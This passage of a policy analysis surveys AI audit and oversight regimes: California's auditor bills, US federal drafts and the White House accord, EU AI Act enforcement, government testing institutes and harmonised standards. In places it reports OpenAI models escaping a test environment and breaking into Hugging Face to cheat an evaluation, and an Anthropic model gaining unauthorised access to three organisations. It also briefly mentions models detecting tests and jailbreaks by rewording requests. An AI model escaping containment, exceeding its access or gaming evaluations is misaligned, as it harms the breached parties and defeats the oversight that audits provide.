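The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, welcomed the August amendments in a letter to McNerney but still opposed the bill. It thought legislators should decide which uses of AI need outside verification and what an audit should examine before creating a class of approved auditors. Otherwise, the state might favour particular methods before anyone knows which ones work.

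The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had given the opposite explanation in July. Its analyst suggested that earlier audit bills had failed because there was no framework for deciding who could conduct audits, what standards auditors must apply and how to keep them independent. The analyst drew this from a letter in which the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade groups opposed AB 1405. They objected that the AI auditing ecosystem was "virtually non-existent", without standard procedures or rules of professional conduct. If legislators accept both objections, they can't require audits until there are qualified auditors, and they can't qualify auditors until audits are required. SB 813 avoids this deadlock by qualifying auditors without requiring audits, though those auditors may have few customers.

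The Alliance's complaint about competence is harder to answer. SB 813 lists matters for the agency to consider but sets no minimum requirements. An applicant does not need to have completed a certain number of assessments, hold accreditation under a recognised scheme, or prove that anyone has independently validated its methods. A state designation could still impress customers and courts. The agency could include all three conditions in its criteria, which the law requires it to align with existing audit standards "to the extent practicable". Whether the designation is evidence of competence depends on those criteria, which the agency has until 2028 to write.

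The Alliance would prefer California to rely on international standards and accreditation, and notes that an ISO/IEC committee has already published more than 20 AI standards. TechNet made a related point about a patchwork of state rules, citing an IVO proposal in Ohio and the pilot in Connecticut. Supporters cared more about speed. McNerney wanted standards from independent experts "who can nimbly adapt to evolving technology", and the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the bill for keeping technical requirements, which quickly become outdated, out of statute. But both were defending a commission that would publish and revise standards. The legislature deleted that commission, so their argument now supports only the flexibility of the designation criteria.

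The letter's sharpest objection is to the word "identified". The July draft gave weight in court to an audit under a standard "published" by the commission, which a judge could have looked up. The commission was later dropped, and the clause now refers to a standard "identified" under the law. The Business Software Alliance asked who identifies it, by what process, and how a court would know whether it fits the system in question. The enacted text does not answer these questions. It directs the agency to "identify and consider" existing standards when it writes the criteria for IVOs, and to convene working groups on the "identification of standards", but it does not create an official list.

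The letter also warned that companies would buy audits defensively, making a voluntary scheme compulsory in practice. It asked for a guarantee that the absence of an audit could not by itself establish fault. The law partly meets this request by preventing liability "solely for failure to comply with a standard", but it does not mention companies that never had an audit. A plaintiff's lawyer may well ask a developer why it didn't get one when its competitors did. Supporters of IVOs presumably welcome this pressure, since the law gives developers few other reasons to take part.

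As an alternative, the Alliance proposed that companies with high-risk uses run their own risk management programmes and impact assessments. These measures may well find problems, but they leave the public relying on each company's account of its own work, a situation outside audits are meant to change.

### A registry, a pilot and a study

AB 1405, which Newsom signed on the same day as SB 813, regulates the people who sell audits. According to the legislature's digest, carried in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the Government Operations Agency must open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. SB 813 uses the same term for audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law.

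Registered auditors will pay an annual fee and display a registration number in their advertising. They must give each client a report with a signed and dated statement that the audit followed the law. Anyone can report misconduct to the agency, which can investigate, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General. Licensed accountants are exempt from some of the reporting and independence rules if they meet certain conditions, because a state board already supervises them.

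The independence rules became weaker before enactment. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of finishing an audit there, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final law replaces the limit on past employment with a general rule against relationships that would reasonably be expected to impair independence. It forbids auditors from seeking or accepting a job with the client during the audit, but they may do so as soon as it ends. That is a significant concession in a field where the developers employ many of the experts.

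The start date also moved from 2027 to 2029. Illinois developers will therefore need auditors a year before California's registry has to open, and just as California's criteria for IVOs are due. An Illinois developer choosing its first auditor can get little help from either California law.

Other states are moving more cautiously. Virginia has opted for a study, and Connecticut for a pilot capped at five IVOs. A state department can watch that few closely, but a pilot with five organisations and a few volunteer clients may not show much about how a competitive market would behave.

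### The federal drafts

Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican of California) and Lori Trahan (Democrat of Massachusetts) released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. It combines an audit requirement like Illinois's with auditor licensing like California's. According to a summary by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the draft would establish a Center for AI Standards and Innovation to license IVOs and require every large frontier developer to retain one twice a year.

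The IVO would check compliance with the Act and assess whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and mitigation of risks were adequate. This goes further than what Illinois requires. In the earlier example of the pathogen threshold, an Illinois auditor need only check that the developer kept to its threshold, while an IVO under the federal draft would also have to assess whether the threshold was low enough. It would rely largely on its own judgement, because the Center's standards for evaluating AI security would be voluntary.

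The draft gives government a larger role than either state does. The Center would set the qualifications, conflict-of-interest rules and standards of practice for IVOs. It would review their audit results, publish aggregate findings, and refer cases to the Attorney General or other agencies. It could also suspend or revoke a licence. Developers would have to give IVOs timely access to unredacted materials, staff and records. The draft resembles Hadfield's design and, like it, would need a Center with enough experts to recognise a poor audit.

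Congress has enacted neither this draft nor the FRONTIER Act, which also relied on licensed private auditors when it was introduced in July. If either became law, Illinois could accept it in place of its own rules, as long as the federal requirements, including those on audits, were substantially equivalent or stricter.

### The White House accord

Only one of these arrangements has a deadline in 2026, and it is voluntary. On 29 September President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported at the time that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal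 force.

The September text had no deadlines, but the companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance with the accord.

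In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, the White House says the controls should monitor the alignment of models in critical areas and ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". That covers an AI agent that breaks into a database, but does not obviously cover a model that explains to a user how to make a toxin. The auditor's task, to "monitor model safety", is broader and much vaguer.

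The companies are thus due to hire their auditors a month before they have to settle the minimum standards. An audit needs criteria, and in January an auditor may have only the company's existing safety framework to use. The auditor could usefully spend the month studying the company's systems. It could also help write the standards, but it would later have to judge its own advice. Because the standards are internal, each company can choose its own, so a good result at one company may not mean the same as a good result at another.

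None of the commitments that Stan lists sets qualifications for the auditor, guarantees access to models or requires anyone to publish the findings. They also set no date by which an auditor must finish. A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract, and its board committee may hold the January review before the auditor has reported.

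## How a state checks models itself

In the American arrangements described so far, private auditors do most of the checking. The EU AI Act gives public officials the power to check models, at least general-purpose models "with systemic risk". These are models whose advanced capabilities could harm health, safety, fundamental rights or society on a large scale across the EU.

The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group once its training has used 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk* (Smith, Stanley and colleagues, 2024) notes that this threshold already covered OpenAI's GPT-4. The European Commission can also add a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's panel of scientists.

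### The developer's duties

Developers of general-purpose models have to document how they trained and tested them, give technical information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. As Smith and colleagues explain, a model with systemic risk brings four more duties. The developer must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing such as red-teaming;
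- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on from attackers.

Developers who publish their weights escape some of the ordinary documentation duties, but they get no exemption from these four.

The Act does not require an outside certificate. Its preamble accepts "internal or independent external testing", so a developer can comply with the evaluation duty using only its own staff.

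The Act leaves most of the detail to a Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and a developer can show compliance in other ways. Meta publicly refused to sign that summer.

Signatories write a safety framework, much as Illinois will require. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes how it works. The developer defines measurable tiers of risk, adds a safety margin for what its tests may have missed, and decides before release whether the model's risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the developer must add safeguards and reassess the model, or hold it back. The developer also sends the AI Office a report of its reasoning and test results before release.

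Developers set their own thresholds in both Europe and Illinois, but European officials see much more. The AI Office receives the complete framework within five business days of its completion, whereas the Illinois Attorney General gets an audit report that the developer has redacted. A European official who thinks a threshold is too high can therefore see how the developer arrived at it.

### From a question to a recall

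In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Gao (2026) writes that besides evaluating and recalling models, the AI Office can demand documents and information under Article 91 and fine developers under Article 101.

Suppose a developer reports that its new model gives attackers little help in breaking into power stations. The Commission can ask for the tests behind that conclusion. If the developer's answer does not settle whether it has complied, the Commission can evaluate the model under Article 92. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can require better safeguards. It can also accept the developer's promise to fix the problem and make that promise binding.

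The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It applies to refusing access or giving misleading answers, as well as to breaking the main duties. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, 3% is $300 million, a hundred times the largest single penalty in Illinois.

The duties began on 2 August 2025 for new models, but developers have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply.

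### The first four months of enforcement

The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, shortly after an incident they seemed well suited to address. Two OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) describes the breach and gives the size of the unit that would evaluate models. According to Gao, Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company blog post.

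The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers before the Office, writes that the Office had been very cooperative until then, but that in the requests it assumed companies had used the preceding year to prepare. It asked developers of models with systemic risk extra questions about their four additional duties. The Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

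On 1 September the Commission confirmed that it had written to more than 30 developers, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), an article on the Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web. The questions covered safety, copyright and transparency. The evaluation unit has 36 people, about one for each developer.

The Commission's tone then hardened. On 11 September a spokesman said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October the Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, disclosed that it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about security, external evaluation and how they monitor people's use of models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which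 summarises a Euronews report, links the requests to the Hugging Face breach and to an Anthropic model that gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office had found them insufficient.

Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, partly because its duties apply to models that a company places on the EU market and so may not cover an agent that was still in a test environment. The only publicly known steps so far are questions and warnings, so nobody yet knows how well the Office can test a model against the developer's wishes.

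### Outside evaluators under the Code

The Code of Practice also brings in private testers. Before release, a signatory must have qualified independent evaluators test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to its own tests, with two exceptions. It can skip the outside tests if the model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one that has already been through the process. It can also skip them if it searched early for evaluators, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

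The first exception saves a developer from commissioning a new study for every small update. It also relies on the developer's judgement that the update is small, a judgement an outsider could usefully check.

After release, signatories must give enough independent evaluators free access to their most advanced models, including versions with minimal safety restrictions, unless an equally safe model is already available to them. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the developer publishes how it selects evaluators and may not retaliate against those who test and publish in good faith. Its disclosure policy should normally allow publication within 30 business days. These evaluators can find faults that the pre-release testers missed, but customers are already using the model by then.

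Outside testing before release was the most contentious part of drafting the Code. In March 2025, the European think tank Interface published a position statement, *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* (Soder and Oueslati, 2025), which argued that such testing should be the default, with an exemption only if a four-week search found no qualified assessor. The final Code came close to this, but a developer can avoid the requirement by not signing.

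Their main argument is that testers of general-purpose models have wide discretion over how they test, so a company that chooses its own tests can, even unintentionally, choose ones its model will pass. They add that EU law already requires outside checks on very large online platforms, medical devices and some machines, and ask why models should be exempt when products such as syringes and boilers are not.

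Industry representatives opposed the requirement. Soder and Oueslati answer the objection that it would stifle innovation by arguing that most European companies will build on someone else's model. A carmaker can make a supplier get certified, but a small software company has to take a large developer's model as it is, so independent results would help it more than they would burden the developer. They accept that there were few qualified evaluators, but argue that guaranteed demand would bring more into the market. To protect trade secrets, they propose that the AI Office accredit evaluators whom developers could trust with confidential material.

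A legal objection is harder to answer. The Act lets developers test their models internally, so a compulsory outside test would go beyond what the Act requires. The drafters could ask for outside testing in a voluntary code, but requiring it of every developer would probably take a change in the law.

Soder and Oueslati's examples are also weaker than their argument. They cite Enron and Wirecard to show why companies should not check themselves, but outside auditors approved both companies' accounts for years. Those scandals support public supervision of auditors at least as well as they support hiring auditors.

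### Britain and the United States test by agreement

The British government set up its AI Security Institute, originally called the AI Safety Institute, in its science and technology department in 2023. Its staff test whether models can help someone make a chemical or biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack, how much the models can do without human help, and how easily an attacker can get past their safeguards. The staff also study whether models detect that they are being tested. The government created the institute without legislation, and its access to unreleased models has depended on agreements with developers.

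The American counterpart began in the Commerce Department on the same basis. In 2024 the two bodies jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. They examined its abilities in biology, cyberattacks and software development, and tried to break its safeguards. In 2025 the American body, by then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The testers didn't need DeepSeek's permission because the company had published their weights.

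The center has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its work became more important in June 2026, when President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models. *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026) reports that the order asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess a frontier model before release. Mollenkamp, of the news service CQ Roll Call, calls these reviews voluntary.

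In practice the government may have more influence than that word suggests. A press release from the office of Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, says the Commerce Department resorted to an export law to shut down two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because of their hacking abilities. Lieu cites the case to argue for a proper shutdown law. An export law may let officials stop a model, but it was not written to specify which tests the model should pass or what its developer must fix.

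Outsiders know little about the reviews. In August, *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) found that many details of the process were still confidential. The next month, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported a lawsuit against federal agencies and criticism of the testing framework from the advocacy group Protect Democracy. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a published test for bioweapons knowledge could show attackers what they need to know. But if officials also keep their criteria secret, outsiders can't judge whether a review was careful.

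### Two bills that would make checks compulsory

In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill for compulsory government testing through an evaluation programme in the Energy Department. Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025) reports that developers could not have deployed an advanced system until they had complied with the programme's requirements. The programme's stated purpose was mainly to gather evidence for later laws. The U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) promises Congress "data-driven options for managing emerging risks".

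Two proposals from December 2026 go further. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, in a release carried by Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet*, by Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), calls the Act a full licensing regime because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The three think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

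Under the MONITOR Act, independent verification organisations (IVOs) rather than the government would do the testing. A regulator in the Commerce Department could refuse approval, but it would rely on evidence that others had gathered.

In September, Schiff (2026) praised the idea of "truly independent monitors within the AI companies" in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*. The SAFE AI Act comes closer to this. Its sponsors, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, published an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft on 2 December. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

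Testing a model before internal use addresses a gap, since a developer's own staff may use it for months before customers can. Such testing would not prevent harm during the tests themselves, which is when the OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face.

The draft covers more than the safety of a finished model. Hashim and colleagues report that the government could require developers to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) adds that breaches would bring civil penalties and that states could adopt stricter rules.

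Most of these measures would take effect 18 months after enactment, but emergency powers to halt a model would apply almost immediately. Even if Congress passed the bill in January 2027, government evaluators might not start work until July 2028, six months after the Illinois audit duty begins.

| | Who tests the model? | Must the developer cooperate? | Can the state stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
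| EU AI Act | The developer first; then the AI Office or experts it appoints, if needed | Yes, or face a fine | No approval needed, but the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| UK AI Security Institute | The institute's staff | By agreement | Not through the institute |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Federal agencies | No | Not under the order itself |
| MONITOR Act (bill) | Independent verification organisations | Yes | Yes, by refusing approval |
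| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the company | Yes | Yes |

### Are public checkers better?

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein and colleagues (2024) examine nine regimes for auditing high-risk industries. They base the choice between public and private auditors on how dangerous the product is, how sensitive the information auditors need is, and how much it costs to verify a company's claims. Advanced AI scores high on all three. They recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical evaluations, especially those that need grey-box or white-box access, while private auditors work in a market under public oversight.

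The best reason to involve the state is that some tests require sensitive information. A tester who asks a model about nuclear weapons has to know which answers are right, and much of that knowledge is classified. Anthropic has worked on such tests since 2024 with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. A private auditor could hire someone with a security clearance, but would still depend on the government for the classified information. The state has no such advantage in testing whether a model gives bad medical advice.

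Public bodies can also have compulsory powers. If a developer refuses access, an auditor can resign or report the refusal, whereas the Commission can fine the developer. But a public body has such powers only if the law grants them. The British institute needs developers' goodwill almost as much as a private evaluator does, and a developer that dislikes its findings could decline to send the next model.

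A public tester also does not have to please a paying client. But governments want their own AI companies to beat foreign rivals, and they buy models for their armies and offices. An official may therefore be under pressure to pass a model quickly, or to treat a company harshly because it has fallen out with the government.

The American center shows how this can happen. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) describes it as an independent division of the Commerce Department whose officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which carries the same Associated Press investigation, the center is tiny, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Outsiders would therefore have trouble finding out if someone changed a test result, though none of this proves that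 anyone has. A law that gave the center a fixed-term director and required it to publish would protect it better than calling it independent.

The shortage of staff is harder to fix by law. Stein and colleagues estimate that the EU or the US could need hundreds of employees to audit advanced AI, as in nuclear safety and the life sciences. The EU's evaluation unit has 36. Britain's institute has recruited more than 100 technical staff, so some experts are willing to work for a government. However, the institute has had no compulsory powers.

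A lack of staff also makes a regulator slow. A review of up to 30 days may work for a flagship model released a few times a year, but not for the almost weekly updates developers make in between. Officials would have to choose which changes to test and rely on the developer or a private auditor for the rest.

This favours the division of labour that Stein and colleagues propose, in which scarce public experts concentrate on the most dangerous capabilities. The EU can already use private expertise without letting the developer choose the tester, because the experts it appoints for an evaluation answer to the Commission.

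## Open standards made binding by law

A government with too few testers can let others do much of the testing. If it makes a published technical standard binding, as the United States does for cars, researchers, customers and rivals can check a developer's declaration of compliance as well as regulators can. Rivals also have a commercial reason to look for failures.

The EU uses a softer version of this for many products. Since 1985, its product laws have stated only "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to *harmonised standards*. A company can ignore a harmonised standard and prove another way that it meets the law, but following the standard gives it a legal advantage.

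### How a standard gets legal force

The European Commission described the procedure in a 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission asks a recognised standards body to write the standard. For AI it asked two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, which draft European standards for general and electrical products. The Commission then checks the finished text against the law and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette.

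Products that meet the standard then have a *presumption of conformity*. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards explains that this moves the burden of proof to public authorities, which must show that a product does not comply.

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, which the AI Act treats as a high-risk use. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Without a standard, the company has to argue that its software is accurate enough, and a regulator may disagree. If a harmonised standard specified how to measure accuracy and what result to reach, the company could run the measurement and keep the record. A regulator who still objected would have to prove that the software did not meet the Act's requirement.

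A weak standard would therefore protect weak products. The European Parliament or a member state can object to a standard, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw its reference. The Commission can also write its own "common specifications" if the standards bodies' work is inadequate, though in early 2026 it had no plan to.

The Commission has requested AI standards in ten areas, including risk management, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, all for high-risk systems. The Act also presumes that developers of general-purpose models comply with its requirements if they follow harmonised standards covering them. But according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested any standards for these models. It points their developers to the Code of Practice, but following the code does not give them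 the presumption of compliance.

### Who writes the standards and who can read them

The drafting committee, JTC 21, dates from June 2021. Experts join it through their national standards bodies. Seven Commission officials attend as observers and explain the law, but they do not write the text.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a nonprofit that tracks lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in 2025 that a few large companies dominated AI standard-setting. In response, the Commission cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the committee's experts.

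That figure is weak evidence of balance. An expert counted as independent may be a consultant with corporate clients, and the complaint asked for consultants to name their clients. A headcount also doesn't show who has time to draft. Outsiders cannot easily check either point, because the committee's online platform lists only the national body that appointed each expert, and a code of conduct restricts participants from naming one another when they repeat what they heard.

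The Commission also defended a central role for industry, because writing standards requires technical knowledge and companies are the main users of the standards. Both points are true, but the companies that know most about a requirement may also save most if it is lenient. Companies' interests differ, however, and Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment.

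Other groups get public money to take part. ANEC, which represents consumers, receives about €1.37 million a year from the EU for all its standards work, including its work on AI. The Commission acknowledges that such groups still struggle with the cost and length of the process.

The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She found no maladministration but encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies to be more open.

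Reading a standard can also cost money. DIN (2026), the German standards body, sells a draft of the AI Act's first standard from €149.80. The EU Court of Justice limited this business in its *Public.Resource.Org* ruling of 5 March 2024. Two nonprofits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, had asked the Commission for copies of harmonised standards on toy safety. The Court ruled that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing them, because their legal effects make them part of EU law.

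The European Commission accepts that it must disclose such standards, but only once the Official Journal refers to them. It says that drafts, minutes and experts' contributions are not part of EU law, and that releasing them would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. Anyone may comment on a draft during a public enquiry. But this ruling gives researchers no right to see the committee's discussions, for example to learn why it dropped a stricter test from an earlier draft.

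### Late standards and a postponed law

CEN and CENELEC missed their April 2025 deadline for delivering the AI standards, then a second one in August. When the Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, it found problems with how detailed the requirements were and how the standards fitted together. Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, blames the complexity of the task, the standards bodies' limited resources and the need for agreement in an unusually large committee. Some of the Act's requirements also had no counterpart in existing international work.

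The two bodies then changed their procedure. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If the public enquiry on a draft went well, the members could skip the final vote and leave any comments for the next version. The target was the last quarter of 2026. This saves time by giving fewer people a say, although the process gets its legitimacy from consensus. Smith describes heated debates among the committee's hundreds of experts about working methods and who may participate.

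The first standard, EN 18286 on quality management, came out in July 2026. It gained legal effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) reports that in July the drafts on risk management and cybersecurity were open for public comment, while those on bias and data quality had not reached that stage. As of 21 October, every standard except EN 18286 was still unfinished.

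The EU therefore postponed the duties that the standards were meant to explain:

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Standalone, such as software for recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Built into a regulated product | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law that made the change, lists among the reasons for it that standards were late and that member states were slow to set up their authorities and arrangements for conformity assessment. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an online edition of the text, says the law took effect on 27 July, six days before the first of these duties would have begun.

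When a legislature waits for a standard before applying a law, the committee drafting the standard gains some control over when the law takes effect, and a company that dislikes the law has a reason to prolong the drafting. None of these sources shows that anyone in JTC 21 prolonged it for that reason. The duties on general-purpose models did not depend on a harmonised standard, and the AI Office began enforcing them on schedule.

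### Why an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't vouch for a model

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI published in 2023, already existed when the EU began to write its own. It requires a company to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, and assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people and society. The company must also keep records, audit itself, have its managers review the results, and correct any problems. It must justify leaving out any of the controls listed in an annex to the standard.

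These requirements apply to the company. Suppose a developer's risk assessment concludes that its model is unlikely to help a poisoner. A certifier can check that the developer has a method for such assessments, that staff followed it and that a responsible manager reviewed the result. The certifier does not have to ask the model any questions about poisons, so two developers could hold the same certificate even if one's model answers them and the other's refuses.

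The certificate can still be useful. Kuch and Kirmes call such certificates "the only trust anchor available" for complex models, because a well-run company controls where it uses a model and monitors its inputs and outputs. That argument fits a bank that uses a model to sort loan applications, but it fits a general-purpose developer less well because thousands of customers decide where to use the developer's model.

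The Commission considered accepting ISO/IEC 42001 as proof of the quality management system that the AI Act requires, but decided against it. It found that the standard uses "risk" in a different sense from the Act and that the two systems have different aims.

EN 18286 fills that gap, but it also deals with management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as requirements and guidance for the quality management systems of organisations that provide AI systems. Under the Commission's checklist, harmonised standards should preferably set requirements on a product's design and properties rather than on a company's competence or resources. The Act requires a quality management system, so this standard had to cover the company. But the drafts that would cover the product more fully, such as those on accuracy and robustness, are among those still unfinished.

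### What a standard could fix now

A standard for general-purpose models could already cover a good deal, as long as it did not try to define "safe":

| Subject | What a standard could specify now | What nobody has settled |
|---|---|---|
| Safety reports | The model version, the tests, who ran them and which safeguards were on | How much evidence makes a risk acceptable |
| Test procedures | The number of attempts, the tools available to the model and the scoring rules | Which score means that the model is safe in use |
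| Incident reports | What counts as an incident, whom to tell and how soon | How to estimate the chance of a disaster from a few near misses |
| Security | Who may reach the weights, how staff log in and what the company records | Whether the controls would stop a well-funded government |
| Robustness and bias | How to describe the method and the data | Which quantity to measure and what threshold to set |

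Security is the easiest of these to standardise, because companies have long experience of protecting valuable data. The EU is also developing standards under its Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of software and connected devices. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* dates the first of these to 18 November 2026. Such standards could be a starting point, but AI developers may need stronger controls than most software companies, because a thief who copies a model's weights gets the whole product.

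Agreed test procedures would help even without a pass mark. Suppose two developers each report that attackers got past their model's safeguards 2% of the time. The first developer counted the share of single attempts that succeeded, while the second counted the share of attackers who succeeded at least once in 100 attempts. If each attempt on the first model has an independent 2% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 2% for the second model. The first model is then far easier to misuse, although both developers published the same figure.

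The best argument for an open standard is that a customer could compare two models without trusting either developer's choice of test. A small developer would not need to find or pay a certifier, and no certifier would be under pressure to please a client. If one tester were careless, another could repeat the work.

However, outsiders can test only what they can reach. A university can send questions to a chatbot, but it cannot see who has access to the weights or test a model that a company uses only internally, so an inspector still has to check claims about these. Because no one has to approve a model before release, a false declaration may also come to light only afterwards, and a developer that has published a model's weights cannot recall the copies the way a carmaker recalls cars.

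### When the developer knows the test

Companies can exploit a published test, as Volkswagen did. In 2015 American regulators revealed that it had programmed diesel cars to recognise the official emissions test and run cleaner during it. University researchers had helped expose the cheating by measuring exhaust on the road, which the official procedure did not require.

A developer could do something similar by training its model on the published test. Suppose a standard listed 1,000 harmful requests and required a model to refuse 99% of them. The developer could pass by training its model to refuse everything on the list, but a user might still get an answer by rewording a request, as researchers did when they put theirs into the past tense. A developer could also train on the test unintentionally, because published questions spread online and can end up in the text that companies collect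 for training.

A standards body could publish the method and some sample questions, but keep the actual test questions secret and replace them regularly. School examinations work this way. But outsiders could no longer repeat the exact test. They could write their own questions using the published method, though differences in difficulty would make their results harder to compare.

Secrecy matters more when publishing the test would be dangerous, as with a bioweapons test. Even without the answers, a detailed scoring guide might show an attacker which steps are hardest. The standard could specify the testers' qualifications and the general procedure, but customers and most researchers could not check the result. Open testing is therefore least practical for some of the catastrophic risks that the Illinois audits are meant to address.

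A government laboratory or a certifier the government trusts would have to hold the secret questions and run the tests. So an open standard for the most dangerous capabilities would still need one of the other two arrangements.

Certifiers also depend on standards. Kuch and Kirmes explain that a certifier assessing a high-risk system under the AI Act audits the company's quality management and inspects the system's technical documentation. They consider writing detailed certification schemes for this work a crucial next step. California, by contrast, removed state standard-setting from SB 813 and left the designated auditors to propose their own methods.

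## What an audit can cover: the model, the product or the whole company

Before an auditor can apply any standard, someone has to decide what to examine. Stan reports that under the White House accord, six companies are to hire auditors to "monitor model safety". Read literally, that phrase covers the models but not the computers that store them, the staff who use them before release or the managers who decide when to release them.

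Outside evaluations have often been narrower still. In September 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, published an evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Its staff wanted to know whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. They gave it five tasks over 10 business days through an API, the interface that lets software send requests to a model. METR (2026) states that it did not check compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies or assess the model's alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developer intends. A customer who heard only that METR had evaluated the model might assume that METR had done both.

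Brundage and colleagues want auditors to treat the whole company as the most important thing to examine. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) says their proposal has the broadest audit scope in the existing literature and contrasts it with AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluators. AEF-1 sets conditions for access to AI systems, data and documents, but does not require access to the development process, the underlying code or the people who built the system.

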